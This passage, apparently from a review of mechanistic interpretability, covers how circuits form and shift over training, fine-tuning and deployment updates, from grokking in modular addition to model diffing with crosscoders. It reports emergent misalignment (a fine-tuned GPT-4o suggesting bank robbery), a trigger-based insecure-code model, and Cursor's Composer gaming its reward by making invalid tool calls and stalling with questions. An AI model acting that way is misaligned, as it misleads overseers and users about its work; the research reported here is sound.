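The evidence for this description is strong. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly follow a single frequency, and replacing their activity with the corresponding formula raised the network's error by only 3%. Removing everything except the five frequencies from the output scores lowered the error by 70%. The description therefore does the task better than the network, because it leaves out a residue that makes the network slightly worse. That residue is needed to predict the network's exact outputs, but not to explain why it adds correctly.

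*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang et al., 2026) reports another detail that the circle summary misses. It studies a simpler network, without attention, trained to add modulo 23. It proves that, under idealised conditions, the neurons' contributions add up to a high score for the right answer and smaller peaks at double each of the two inputs. For 3 + 4, the scores are proportional to 10.5 for the answer 7, 4.75 for 6 and 8, and −1 for everything else. The smaller peaks are systematic, so a complete description of the scores would have to include them.

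*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that the circle method also appears in a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. But modular addition is a very favourable case for interpretability. In a later review of *a mechanistic interpretability analysis of grokking*, an earlier write-up of the work, Nanda said that people often overrate it, and that a small model on a clean task had made interpretability unusually easy.

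### From memorising to adding

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs), its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call *grokking*. If Nanda and colleagues had looked only at the network's answers, they would have concluded that it suddenly learned to add.

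Nanda and colleagues used the final description to look inside earlier checkpoints. They defined two measures, both based on the network's *loss*, the error that training tries to reduce:

- *Restricted loss* is the error when only the five final frequencies remain in the output scores. If it is low, the circle method already works by itself.
- *Excluded loss* is the error on the training pairs when researchers remove those five frequencies and keep everything else. If it is low, the network can still answer from memory.

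| Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | memorisation |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | circuit formation |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | clean-up |

During the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, the network was moving from one mechanism to another, but its ordinary error stayed flat on both training and unseen pairs. Its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only during clean-up, when the circle method was already in place and the memorised answers were disappearing.

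The main cause seems to be *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. The circle method needs smaller weights than memorisation, so weight decay favours it once both can answer the training pairs. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks did not grok.

A complete description of the checkpoint at epoch 5,000 would have to include both mechanisms and how much each contributes. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that only two kinds of circuit matter to the loss in this task, those that memorise and those that generalise. It could not measure the strength of each kind directly, so it used the score that each gives the right answer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the change as a transition from rote memorisation to principled understanding. If so, the transition cannot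 be assigned to an exact epoch, because the network did some of both for thousands of epochs.

Both of Nanda and colleagues' measures require knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, so a researcher at epoch 1,400 could not have calculated either one. Nanda and colleagues also had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

Networks that end up with much the same method can also develop it differently. He et al. trained a network on 75% of the pairs, with stronger weight decay. Its frequencies were already competing during memorisation, and its weights kept growing while accuracy on unseen pairs first improved, whereas in the network of Nanda et al. the weights were already shrinking during circuit formation. The network of He et al. first learned pairs whose mirror image was also in the training data, such as 3 + 4 and 4 + 3. Meanwhile, its accuracy on training pairs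 without a mirror image fell to zero, and it memorised those only afterwards.

### Stable algorithms in changing heads

A language model learns many things at once, so its development is harder to follow. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, across 300 billion tokens of training. The Pythia family has 154 saved checkpoints for each model size.

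They chose four tasks that even small models can learn:

- naming the indirect object, as in the Mary and John sentences;
- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name;
- completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year;
- choosing "are" rather than "is" after "The keys on the cabinet".

At each checkpoint, an automatic search looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. Models of different sizes learned each task after a similar number of tokens, and the relevant heads appeared just before the ability or at about the same time. Most models' induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens. *Name-mover heads*, which copy the right name to the output, formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens.

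Individual heads sometimes lost their roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. The model's main *successor head*, which raises the probability of the next item in a sequence (such as 12 after 11), lost that behaviour near the end of training, just as a head six layers later gained it. The model's performance hardly changed. Tigges and colleagues thought self-repair might be part of the reason, but did not test this.

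They then checked whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, using the indirect-object task. First they worked out the circuit at the end of training. Then they measured, at earlier checkpoints, how much each step still depended on the heads that were supposed to supply it:

share = effect of ablating those heads ÷ effect of ablating every head that could supply that step.

For example, the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name should account for much of what the name-mover heads receive. Once the circuit had formed, these shares were stable in every model tested, from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that directly produce the answer. None of the measures changed much when heads switched roles.

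A researcher who studied the 160-million-parameter model after 10 billion tokens could describe an algorithm that the model still used after 300 billion. But if they ablated the layer 4 head to stop the finished model from copying names, they would be ablating the wrong part.

This is good evidence that an algorithm can outlast its components, but weaker evidence that the description stayed complete. The researchers built their test around the final algorithm, so it could detect that algorithm but could not rule out other contributions. With a share of 50%, other routes could still contribute substantially. The 160-million-parameter model also differed from the larger models in that it did not use the heads that detect duplicate names in them.

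Tigges and colleagues also measured how much the circuits at different checkpoints overlapped, dividing the number of parts two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Larger models generally had higher and steadier overlap, but the pronoun circuit changed considerably even late in training. These figures are less reliable than the observations of individual heads, because when either of two heads is enough for a task, a search may pick different heads at different checkpoints even if the network has not changed.

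All the models came from one family and learned simple tasks, and only the indirect-object algorithm was checked in detail across training. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. Biderman and colleagues cite other work in which even the high-level mechanism varied widely between training runs, causing the models to behave differently on unusual inputs. So an algorithm that is stable within one run may not appear in another.

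### Mechanisms that appear and then fade

In some mechanisms, even the algorithm does not last. Olsson and colleagues found that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt, improved as induction heads formed. Biderman and colleagues review later results that complicate this connection. Singh and colleagues found in 2023 that in-context learning can be present only early in training. Yin and Steinhardt found in 2025 that language models rely less on induction heads for a task as they memorise it in their weights.

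Here a model replaces a general method with memorised answers. This resembles grokking in reverse, since the modular-addition network went from memorised answers to a general method. Suppose a model early in training completes a song lyric by copying the line from earlier in the prompt, and after more training completes it from memory. Its output could be the same both times, but a description based on induction would be true only of the earlier checkpoint. The later checkpoint might still have induction heads that work on patterns such as A B C A B, so finding them would not show that the model uses them for the lyric.

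Training can also leave behind parts that no longer help. Researchers once hoped that neurons that respond to a single class of image, such as dogs, would make image classifiers easy to understand. According to Biderman and colleagues, later work found that these neurons damage performance and are remnants of early training. Ablating such a neuron could show that it is unhelpful in the finished network, but its training history explains why it is there.

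### Following a feature from one checkpoint to the next

To tell whether a feature appeared, changed or faded, researchers have to recognise it at different checkpoints. One method is to train a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint and match the features. But *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that this is error-prone, because two autoencoders with different random starts learn partly different features. A feature that seems to have vanished may just be missing from the later checkpoint's autoencoder.

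A *crosscoder* avoids the matching step by learning one set of features for all the checkpoints together. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes the method, which in simplified form computes:

f = σ(Σ_c W_enc^c a^c)

â^c = W_dec^c f

For a given piece of text, a^c is the model's activations at checkpoint c, f is the activity of the shared features, σ is a function that helps keep most features inactive, and â^c is the reconstruction of a^c. Each checkpoint has its own decoding matrix, W_dec^c, so a feature's direction and strength can differ between checkpoints. If a feature's strength is 0 at the first two checkpoints, 0.8 at the third and 1 at the fourth, it probably emerged between the second and the third.

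*Learning to Read Out* applies the same approach to the weight matrix that turns a model's final activations into scores for each token. There, a feature's strength at each checkpoint is how far it can move the scores of its tokens.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) warns against treating the shared features as ground truth and calls the tracking approximate. In the simplified version above, for a given text, a feature has the same activity at every checkpoint, and only its direction and strength can change. If a feature gradually came to respond to new kinds of text, a crosscoder might split it into several features or fail to distinguish its stages.

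Checkpoints can help test interpretability methods. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders produce plausible interpretations even for an untrained network with random weights. If researchers find the same features in a network before and after training, those features may reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned.

### Neurons that broaden as they grow

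Cammarata reports seeing single neurons change gradually, which is the kind of change a crosscoder might handle badly. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this pattern *recursive generalization* and compares the neuron to a branch that grows smaller branches. Each step makes sense given the one before, though the first and last have little in common.

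The idea goes back to a 2021 paper that Cammarata worked on, before researchers could easily watch neurons grow over training. Cammarata now says the pattern "holds up everywhere I've seen". When Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 image model and followed the least understandable neurons, they were expanding into related territory. Differences between models of different sizes are also consistent with the pattern. In a smaller version of an image model, one neuron may cover many kinds of car, while a larger version has separate neurons for specific cars.

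The essay calls this a working hypothesis. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review reported that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. The "iy" neuron is only one case, so it can't show how many neurons develop this way or how often their earlier responses disappear.

If the pattern is common, labels go out of date in a way that is easy to miss. Suppose a researcher labels the neuron "detects iy" at an early checkpoint and later tests the label on text that contains "iy". The label passes because the neuron still responds. But the neuron now also responds to "do it yourself", and the researcher would discover this only by searching all kinds of text for whatever activates it. The old label is now incomplete, whereas an old label for the Pythia head that stopped copying names would be false.

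The history also affects how a researcher interprets the finished neuron. Someone who examined only the last checkpoint might see "iy" and "do it yourself" as unrelated and conclude that the neuron mixes concepts arbitrarily. Knowing that "diy" came in between explains the combination. It may also suggest other phrases the neuron responds to, such as ones related to home repairs, but the researcher would have to test these on the finished neuron because not every possible association will have formed.

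### Explaining training instead of the finished network

If mechanisms form, move and fade, it may seem better to explain the process that produces them. Biderman and colleagues argue for this, and say the field too often waits until training is over and then patches what went wrong. They want researchers to be able to do the following, in increasing order of difficulty: predict a model's properties from its training set-up, intervene when training is heading towards a bad result, and design training that reliably produces the properties they want.

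*Scaling laws* predict a model's final loss fairly accurately from its size and computing budget. Specific properties are much harder to predict. For example, nobody can yet say reliably which passages a large model will memorise from a given dataset without training it. In a study of how grammar develops during training, Chen and colleagues saw that language models suddenly developed an internal representation of sentence structure shortly before their grammar improved. They then changed when the representation appeared and confirmed that it helped cause the improvement, which is stronger evidence than the timing alone.

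Biderman and colleagues also think that naming a particular neuron is often the wrong level of description, because training moves functions around. They think a scientific theory should describe what stays the same. This approach suits a general theory better than work on one particular model.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* proposes a more mathematical theory called *learning mechanics*. The paper argues that training is hard to explain because it is complex, since researchers already know the architecture, the data and the rule for updating the weights, and can record every weight at every step. Learning mechanics would handle this complexity as physicists do with a gas, by predicting averages rather than following each molecule. It would start with simple cases that researchers can solve exactly, and with regularities such as scaling laws.

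According to the proposal, the theory should not try to describe everything, since a map at full resolution would be as big as the world. Learning mechanics would be the physics of deep learning, and the details would be left to mechanistic interpretability, its biology. A theory of averages could describe the averages correctly and still miss a rare trigger, such as the year 2024 in the model that wrote insecure code.

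Another approach draws on *singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many settings of the weights produce the same function. The theory compares regions of possible weights by a quantity called free energy, which is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n.

In this formula, n is the number of training examples, L is the average error of the best solution in the region, and λ, the *learning coefficient*, measures how complex that solution is. The coefficient is low when many nearby settings of the weights work almost equally well. Regions with lower F are more probable.

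Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.10 and λ = 5, while a more complex one has L = 0.09 and λ = 50. With 10,000 examples, F is about 1,046 for the simple solution and 1,361 for the complex one, and the lower F favours the simple one. With 100,000 examples, F is about 10,058 for the simple solution and 9,576 for the complex one, which favours the complex one. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect fairly abrupt switches between kinds of solution as data accumulates.

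In 2023, Hoogland and colleagues proposed using this theory to study how networks develop. Researchers can estimate the learning coefficient at successive checkpoints, and a sudden change may mark the start of a new stage. But the formula describes an idealised Bayesian learner, which considers every setting of the weights at once, whereas real training follows a single path. Researchers therefore must test whether the stages match changes in mechanism. The coefficient is also a single number, so it can suggest when to look for a new mechanism but not what the mechanism does.

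Researchers who theorize about training also have trouble deciding what counts as a mechanism. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) considers the idea that circuits compete during training somewhat as organisms do under natural selection. The essay concludes that the predictions vary greatly with what counts as a circuit, and that this question, which had looked like a detail, is the main source of confusion. Researchers who study training therefore still have to choose their units, but training may help them choose, since parts that strengthen and weaken together are good candidates for belonging to one circuit.

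### How a network came about and how it works

Siegel and Craver distinguish two kinds of explanation that are easy to confuse here. An *etiological* explanation gives the causes that led to something, and a *constitutive* explanation shows how its parts produce it now. Both are legitimate, but neither can replace the other. For example, one can explain why the kidney regulates the concentration of the blood by describing how kidneys evolved and develop in the embryo, or what the parts of a working kidney do.

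Their example of a balloon shows how one law can succeed at the first task and fail at the second. If Anna heats a balloon with a hairdryer and it pops, the gas law helps explain why, because it relates temperature to volume and pressure. If someone asks why gases expand when heated, the gas law only restates the fact more precisely, and an explanation has to mention molecules. Similarly, scaling laws can help explain why one model has a lower loss than another trained on less data, but not how either model predicts the next word.

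Researchers have much of both the constitutive and the etiological explanation for modular addition. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses this task to illustrate that interpretability can show how networks learn an algorithm as well as how they carry it out. The circle method is a constitutive explanation of why the trained network answers 3 + 4 correctly. Weight decay is part of the etiological explanation of why the network stopped relying on memorized answers.

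He and colleagues take the etiological explanation down to single neurons. In their network, each neuron starts with a random mixture of all 11 frequencies available modulo 23. For each frequency, the neuron's input weights contain a wave with some starting angle φ and its output weights a wave with some starting angle ψ. How fast that frequency grows depends on

cos(2φ − ψ).

A frequency grows fastest when ψ is exactly twice φ, and training gradually pushes the two angles towards that relation. The frequency that starts with the strongest waves and the best alignment grows faster and faster until it dominates the neuron. He and colleagues proved this for small random starting weights and a simplified type of neuron. This explains why one neuron ends up with frequency 3 and its neighbour with frequency 8, which can't be worked out from the circle method alone.

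Few explanations of how a mechanism forms are as detailed as this. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) work towards a similar theory for recurrent networks that learn to track whether a stream of digits contains an odd or even number of ones. Some of these networks generalise to sequences far longer than those they trained on, which implies that they have learned an algorithm. For large language models, researchers usually know only when a mechanism appeared during training, and perhaps that changing the data would delay it.

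Even a perfect account of how a network was trained would not be a complete mechanistic description of it. If someone typed the trained weights of the modular-addition network into a new network by hand, the copy would have a different history but would add in exactly the same way, and the circle method would explain it equally well. The same training rule can also produce networks that use different frequencies when they start from different weights.

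An account of training is more useful for checkpoints that do not exist yet. A researcher who fully understood the modular-addition network at epoch 5,000 would know that it contained both a working circle method and a store of memorised answers, but could not tell from that alone which would remain at epoch 14,000. If the researcher also knew that training would continue with weight decay, they could predict that the memorised answers would disappear.

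## What fine-tuning and later updates do to a description

Pretraining is rarely the last change to a model's weights. Developers fine-tune the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests or write better code, and they may update it again after release. Suppose a researcher has described how the model does some task before one of these changes. There are three possible outcomes:

- The model keeps the old mechanism, and the description still holds.
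- The old mechanism gets stronger or takes a new route through the network. The description is still right about some parts but leaves others out.
- A different mechanism replaces the old one. The description is now false, even if the model gives the same answers.

### Keeping track of boxes

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) give the best-known evidence that mechanisms survive fine-tuning. They gave Llama-7B sentences such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", with seven boxes in all, and had it complete "Box F contains the". They traced the ability to a circuit of 72 attention heads. The circuit finds the position of the right object in the passage, passes that position to the end of the prompt and uses it to look up the object.

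They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model. As in the indirect-object study, they left the neurons intact and ablated all the other heads.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy of the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

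Random circuits of the same size got almost every answer wrong. The groups of heads also had the same roles in all four models. When the researchers copied activations from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B's circuit, Llama-7B improved, mainly because it received better information about position. They concluded that fine-tuning enhances a mechanism rather than fundamentally changing it.

The old circuit of 72 heads recovers 88 to 89% of the arithmetic-tuned models' accuracy, but this figure overstates how complete the old description is, because the model already had most of that accuracy before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on arithmetic added 16 percentage points, while the 72 heads running alone gained only 6 or 7. When Prakash and colleagues searched the arithmetic-tuned models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included roughly all of the original ones. A description of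 the algorithm would still have been correct after this fine-tuning, but a list of the original heads would have missed more than half of the heads in the new circuits.

### Learning sums the model used to get wrong

Llama-7B could already track boxes fairly well, so fine-tuning had a working mechanism to build on. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose five kinds of problem that models initially do badly: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples, and linear functions. Pythia-1.4B answered 16% to 40% of the problems correctly before fine-tuning, depending on the task, and 80% to 99% afterwards in one of their set-ups.

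Researchers searched for a circuit before fine-tuning and at ten checkpoints during it, each time keeping the 5% of connections that seemed to matter most. Faithfulness was above 80% throughout for most tasks. The exception was addition and subtraction, where it started at 77.5%.

The researchers looked for a new circuit at every checkpoint, so these scores show that a small circuit could approximate the model at each stage, not that the original circuit stayed faithful. Before fine-tuning, the model it approximated got most of the answers wrong.

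To measure how much the circuits changed, they calculated an average rate over n steps from one checkpoint to the next:

change rate = (1/n) Σₜ (number changed between checkpoints t and t+1) ÷ (number in the first circuit).

If a circuit starts with 1,000 connections, and 200 change in the first step and 100 in the second, the rate is the average of 20% and 10%, or 15%. In the three tasks reported in most detail, the rate for connections was two to three times the rate for nodes (attention heads and layers of neurons). The changes became smaller as accuracy levelled off. Most of the changed connections were in the middle layers, while the early layers hardly changed. The same general pattern appeared in two larger models and with several methods of fine-tuning.

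Part of the difference between nodes and connections comes from how they are measured. A node stays in the circuit as long as one of its connections does, so connections can be added or removed without changing the set of nodes. Some connections may also drop out only because their scores were near the cutoff.

But the changes do seem to indicate where learning happens. Wang, Hu and colleagues used them to pick five layers to give more trainable weights. Accuracy on sums with numbers up to 300 was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they picked five layers at random. This is decent evidence of rerouting, though they did not identify the algorithm the model used before or after.

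### Turning a left-to-right model into one that fills blanks

Most language models write from left to right. A *masked diffusion model* starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds, using the text on both sides. Training one from scratch is expensive, so developers sometimes convert an ordinary model by training it further. This conversion is a much bigger change than teaching a model arithmetic, so it is a good case for finding mechanisms that do not survive further training.

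*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, January 2026) compares two 7-billion-parameter autoregressive models with the masked diffusion models converted from them: Qwen2.5 with Dream, and LLaMA-2 with DiffuLLaMA. In two of the four tasks, naming the indirect object and completing a year with a later one, the model can find the answer from the preceding text. The other two require it to take account of the whole sequence. In Countdown, it must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7 (3 × 5 + 7). In semantic infilling, it supplies a missing phrase between two passages.

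For each model and task, they kept the 1,000 most important connections. They also calculated the average depth of the computation,

average layer = Σₗ l Aₗ ÷ Σₗ Aₗ,

where Aₗ is the total importance of the parts in layer l. The table below converts their overlap scores into approximate numbers of shared connections.

| Task | Models | Shared connections, out of 1,000 | Average layer, before → after |
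|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Qwen / Dream | 320 | 17.5 → 20.4 |
| | LLaMA / DiffuLLaMA | 160 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | Qwen / Dream | 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 |
| | LLaMA / DiffuLLaMA | 100 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen / Dream | 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 |
| | LLaMA / DiffuLLaMA | 60 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Infilling | Qwen / Dream | 370 | 13.7 → 3.8 |
| | LLaMA / DiffuLLaMA | 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

The computation for the indirect-object task changed the least. The two versions in the Qwen pair shared only about a third of their top connections, but ablating the shared ones cut accuracy to 28.1%, while ablating an equally large random set of unshared connections left it at 92.4%. The year task changed by an intermediate amount, as its computation moved four to six layers earlier. The computation for Countdown and infilling moved by nine to twelve layers, and ablating early layers hurt performance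 on Countdown far more than ablating late ones.

Overlap alone would not support this division, because infilling shares more connections than the indirect-object task in the Qwen pair but far fewer in the LLaMA pair. The results for depth are more consistent.

The labels on a network's parts may stop being accurate even where the connections between those parts survive. In Qwen, some of the most important heads for the indirect-object task favoured people's names, such as "Dan" and "Ben". Important parts of Dream were more likely to favour other proper nouns, such as "Kremlin", and the evidence for the right name was spread over more parts.

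Countdown is the strongest case here for replacement, but Kong and colleagues compared the models only on problems that both solved, about 20% of the Countdown set. They do not regard the 1,000 connections as a complete circuit, and they didn't identify the algorithm in either model. The computation clearly moved and probably changed, but some of the same method may now run in earlier layers.

### Comparing two versions directly

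Checking old circuits one at a time only covers behaviours that somebody has already studied. *Model diffing* instead looks for whatever differs between two versions of a model. One way to do this is with a crosscoder, the tool that researchers also use to follow features across pretraining checkpoints:

1. Run both versions on the same text and record their activations at the same layer.
2. Train one shared set of features to rebuild both sets of activations, with a separate direction for each version.
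3. Compare the lengths of each feature's two directions. If one length is near zero, that version apparently doesn't use the feature.
4. List the features that differ, and label them by reading the texts that activate them most.
5. Strengthen or weaken those features in the model to see whether its behaviour changes.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared Gemma 2 2B before and after its training as a chatbot. They scored each feature by

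½ (1 + (c − b) / max(c, b)),

where b is the length of its direction in the base model and c its length in the chat model. Equal lengths give 0.5. Lengths of 0.1 and 2 give 0.975, and anything above 0.9 counts as chat-only.

Many features on the chat-only list turned out to exist in both models. The cause was the penalty that the original crosscoder used to keep most features inactive, which for each feature is its activity multiplied by (b + c). It produces two kinds of false positive:

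- *Complete shrinkage*: the base model uses a feature weakly, and the penalty pushes b all the way to zero.
- *Latent decoupling*: the crosscoder stores one concept as separate features for the two models. The penalty does nothing to prevent this, because two features with lengths (b, 0) and (0, c) cost as much as one feature with lengths (b, c).

To catch these errors, the researchers measured how much each supposedly chat-only feature would help rebuild the base model's activations, relative to how much it would help rebuild the chat model's. A ratio near zero means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means both models have it. Most of the 3,176 features on the original list failed this check.

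To fix this, they dropped the penalty and kept only the most active features across each batch of text, a method called BatchTopK. This method doesn't push short directions toward zero, and it makes duplicate features wasteful because only a limited number can be active. Most of the chat-only features it found were genuine. These included one that responds when a user states something false and several that respond to different reasons for refusing a request.

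The better list was still incomplete. When Minder and colleagues used every feature in the crosscoder to convert the base model's activations into the chat model's, they closed 78% of the gap between the two models' predictions over roughly the first nine tokens of a response, but only 59% over whole responses. They also could not tell whether chat training had created a feature or changed when an existing one becomes active.

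Crosscoders can miss changes too, especially after narrow fine-tuning. A small change that rarely matters contributes little to the overall error, so the crosscoder spends its features on what the two models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, set aside 80% of the features for differences and added a term to the training objective:

‖(a_new − a_old) − (W_new − W_old) z‖²

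Here a_old and a_new are the two models' activations, W_old and W_new turn features back into activations, and z is the activity of the reserved features. The term is small only if those features account for the difference between the activations. In ten models that researchers had trained to behave oddly, such as by treating a false claim as true or keeping a word secret, the method found features that controlled the behaviour. These tests were favourable because the researchers knew which behaviour to look for, which an auditor examining a new release would not.

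### From bad car advice to robbing a bank

Narrow fine-tuning can have broad effects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect with other kinds of bad data. After they trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, it responded to a request for ways to make money quickly with suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

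To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data. They applied it to the model before and after fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most on 44 test prompts. Then they strengthened each one in the original model to see which caused misalignment. A "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave much better.

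In this example, an old set of features remained useful after an update. A description of the original GPT-4o could have included the toxic persona feature and been right about its effect. After the update, that description would have been wrong about when the feature was active, and so about how the model would answer a question about money.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Only 7 to 27% of features changed their average activity, so most entries in a description might not need updating. But the size of a feature's change did not predict how much it affected misalignment. Most of the features that changed the most had no obvious connection to misalignment, so updating only their entries would not be enough.

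Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. This shows that the feature is enough to cause misalignment, but not that fine-tuning works through it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, Vetter and colleagues weakened the features that were best at causing misalignment, but this did not reliably remove it from the fine-tuned models. Those models may reach the same behaviour by another route, as a network with an OR gate can.

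### How often deployed models change

How much this matters depends on how often developers change a model after releasing it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) says that developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and release it, then later release an updated version. Users often have little information about how frequently this happens. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* adds that telling a chatbot it did well does not change its weights. A chatbot that remembers a user's name normally looks it up and adds it to the context.

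With *continual learning*, a model's weights would change as it worked, so training and use would no longer be separate. According to Lawfare, researchers have not yet made this robust enough for large language models, and the Oxford article also judged that it had not yet reached the leading models at scale. *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that it may be closer than people assume, and that much alignment research depends on frozen weights.

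Some products already come fairly close. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, trains its Composer model on how people respond to the model's work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the result and releases it. Running this cycle continuously would produce more than 1,700 versions a year, although each is a fixed checkpoint until the next replaces it.

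The behaviour of these versions can drift in ways nobody intended. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to use a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, since this let it avoid a penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. Both strategies were visible in the model's behaviour, but a mechanistic description from a week earlier would not have covered them.

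The Oxford article proposes *differential interpretability*, which would check whether safety-related mechanisms survive each update. For instance, if researchers knew the 50 features that implement refusal, they could monitor those features instead of testing huge numbers of prompts, which could give early warning if an update damaged them. This monitoring would not detect a new mechanism that bypassed all 50, and the arithmetic-tuned versions of Llama-7B show that fine-tuning can add many new parts while leaving the old ones in place.

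### Updating a description or starting again

There seems to be no published comparison of what the two options cost in working hours or computing. The closest evidence is about how much there is to describe. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, studied models that developers had fine-tuned to reason at length before answering. They kept the original model's neurons and trained a small set of features, T, to supply only what fine-tuning had changed:

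new neurons' output ≈ old neurons' output + T(x),

where x is the input to a layer's neurons. This needed between 0.1 and 10 active features per token, compared with 20 to 200 for a typical transcoder that replaces the neurons entirely. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the most detailed version disagreed with the fine-tuned model about the most likely next token 9.2% of the time. Without T the figure was 28.5%.

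The researchers used these features to explain why the fine-tuned model so often writes "wait" and reconsiders. They traced this behaviour to about 5,600 features, or 2.5% of the total. Removing them more than halved the length of the model's responses, and accuracy did not fall on three of four benchmarks.

So describing a change can take about a tenth as many active features as describing the whole model. But this only helps if the original model has already been described. Hu, Ward and colleagues found that the hesitation relied largely on computation in the base model, which T leaves unexplained. They also took the fine-tuned model's attention as given, so an account of the update would still need to cover any changes there. Nobody has a complete description of a large language model to update, and a partial description would remain partial even after adding an accurate account of the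 changes.

The easiest first step is to test the old description on the new weights. Prakash and colleagues needed only 500 examples to measure how well their 72 heads worked in each fine-tuned model. A low score would have meant starting again. Even with a high score, they needed a new search to find another 103 heads and learn what fine-tuning had added.

Reusing labels could also save work. *SharedSAE (2026)* trains one set of features across several language models, partly because labelling features is expensive. If the existing features fit a new model, researchers can start from the old labels, though they would have to check that each feature still has the same effects. Researchers can compare models even when a developer switches to a different architecture. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders (2026)* compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations.

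If a model changes every few hours, comparing each version with the one before would let small errors build up. Cursor built both Composer 2 and its successor on the same open checkpoint, Kimi K2.5, according to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*. Researchers could avoid the build-up of errors by describing that checkpoint once and comparing every later version with it. The further a version had moved from the checkpoint, the less work this would save, and for a change as large as the one in Countdown it might save none.

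## How mechanisms vary with context when the weights are fixed

A model's weights stay the same between updates, but how the model uses them still depends on the input. A description of a single checkpoint therefore has to cover every way the model uses those weights in different contexts.

### One set of weights, many computations

Attention heads show this most directly. A head multiplies each token's activations by three fixed matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. It then computes

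a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) ÷ Σ_{m ≤ i} exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

output_i = Σ_{j ≤ i} a_ij v_j

where a_ij is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, and d is the number of entries in a query. The three matrices are weights, so they stay fixed, but the shares a_ij control how information moves between positions, and the head calculates them afresh for every input.

An induction head at the last token of A B C A B attends mostly to the third position, where C follows the first B. If the scaled score q · k / √d is 4 for that position and 0 for the other four, the third position gets e⁴/(e⁴ + 4) ≈ 54.6/58.6, or 93% of the attention. In B C A A B, C follows the first B at the second position, so that position gets 93% and the third gets less than 2%. The model predicts C both times but takes it from a different position. Attribution graphs hold these attention shares fixed, which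 is one reason each graph explains only one prompt.

Neurons can also take turns. A network can compute the distance between two numbers with two neurons:

|x − y| = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)

| x | y | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
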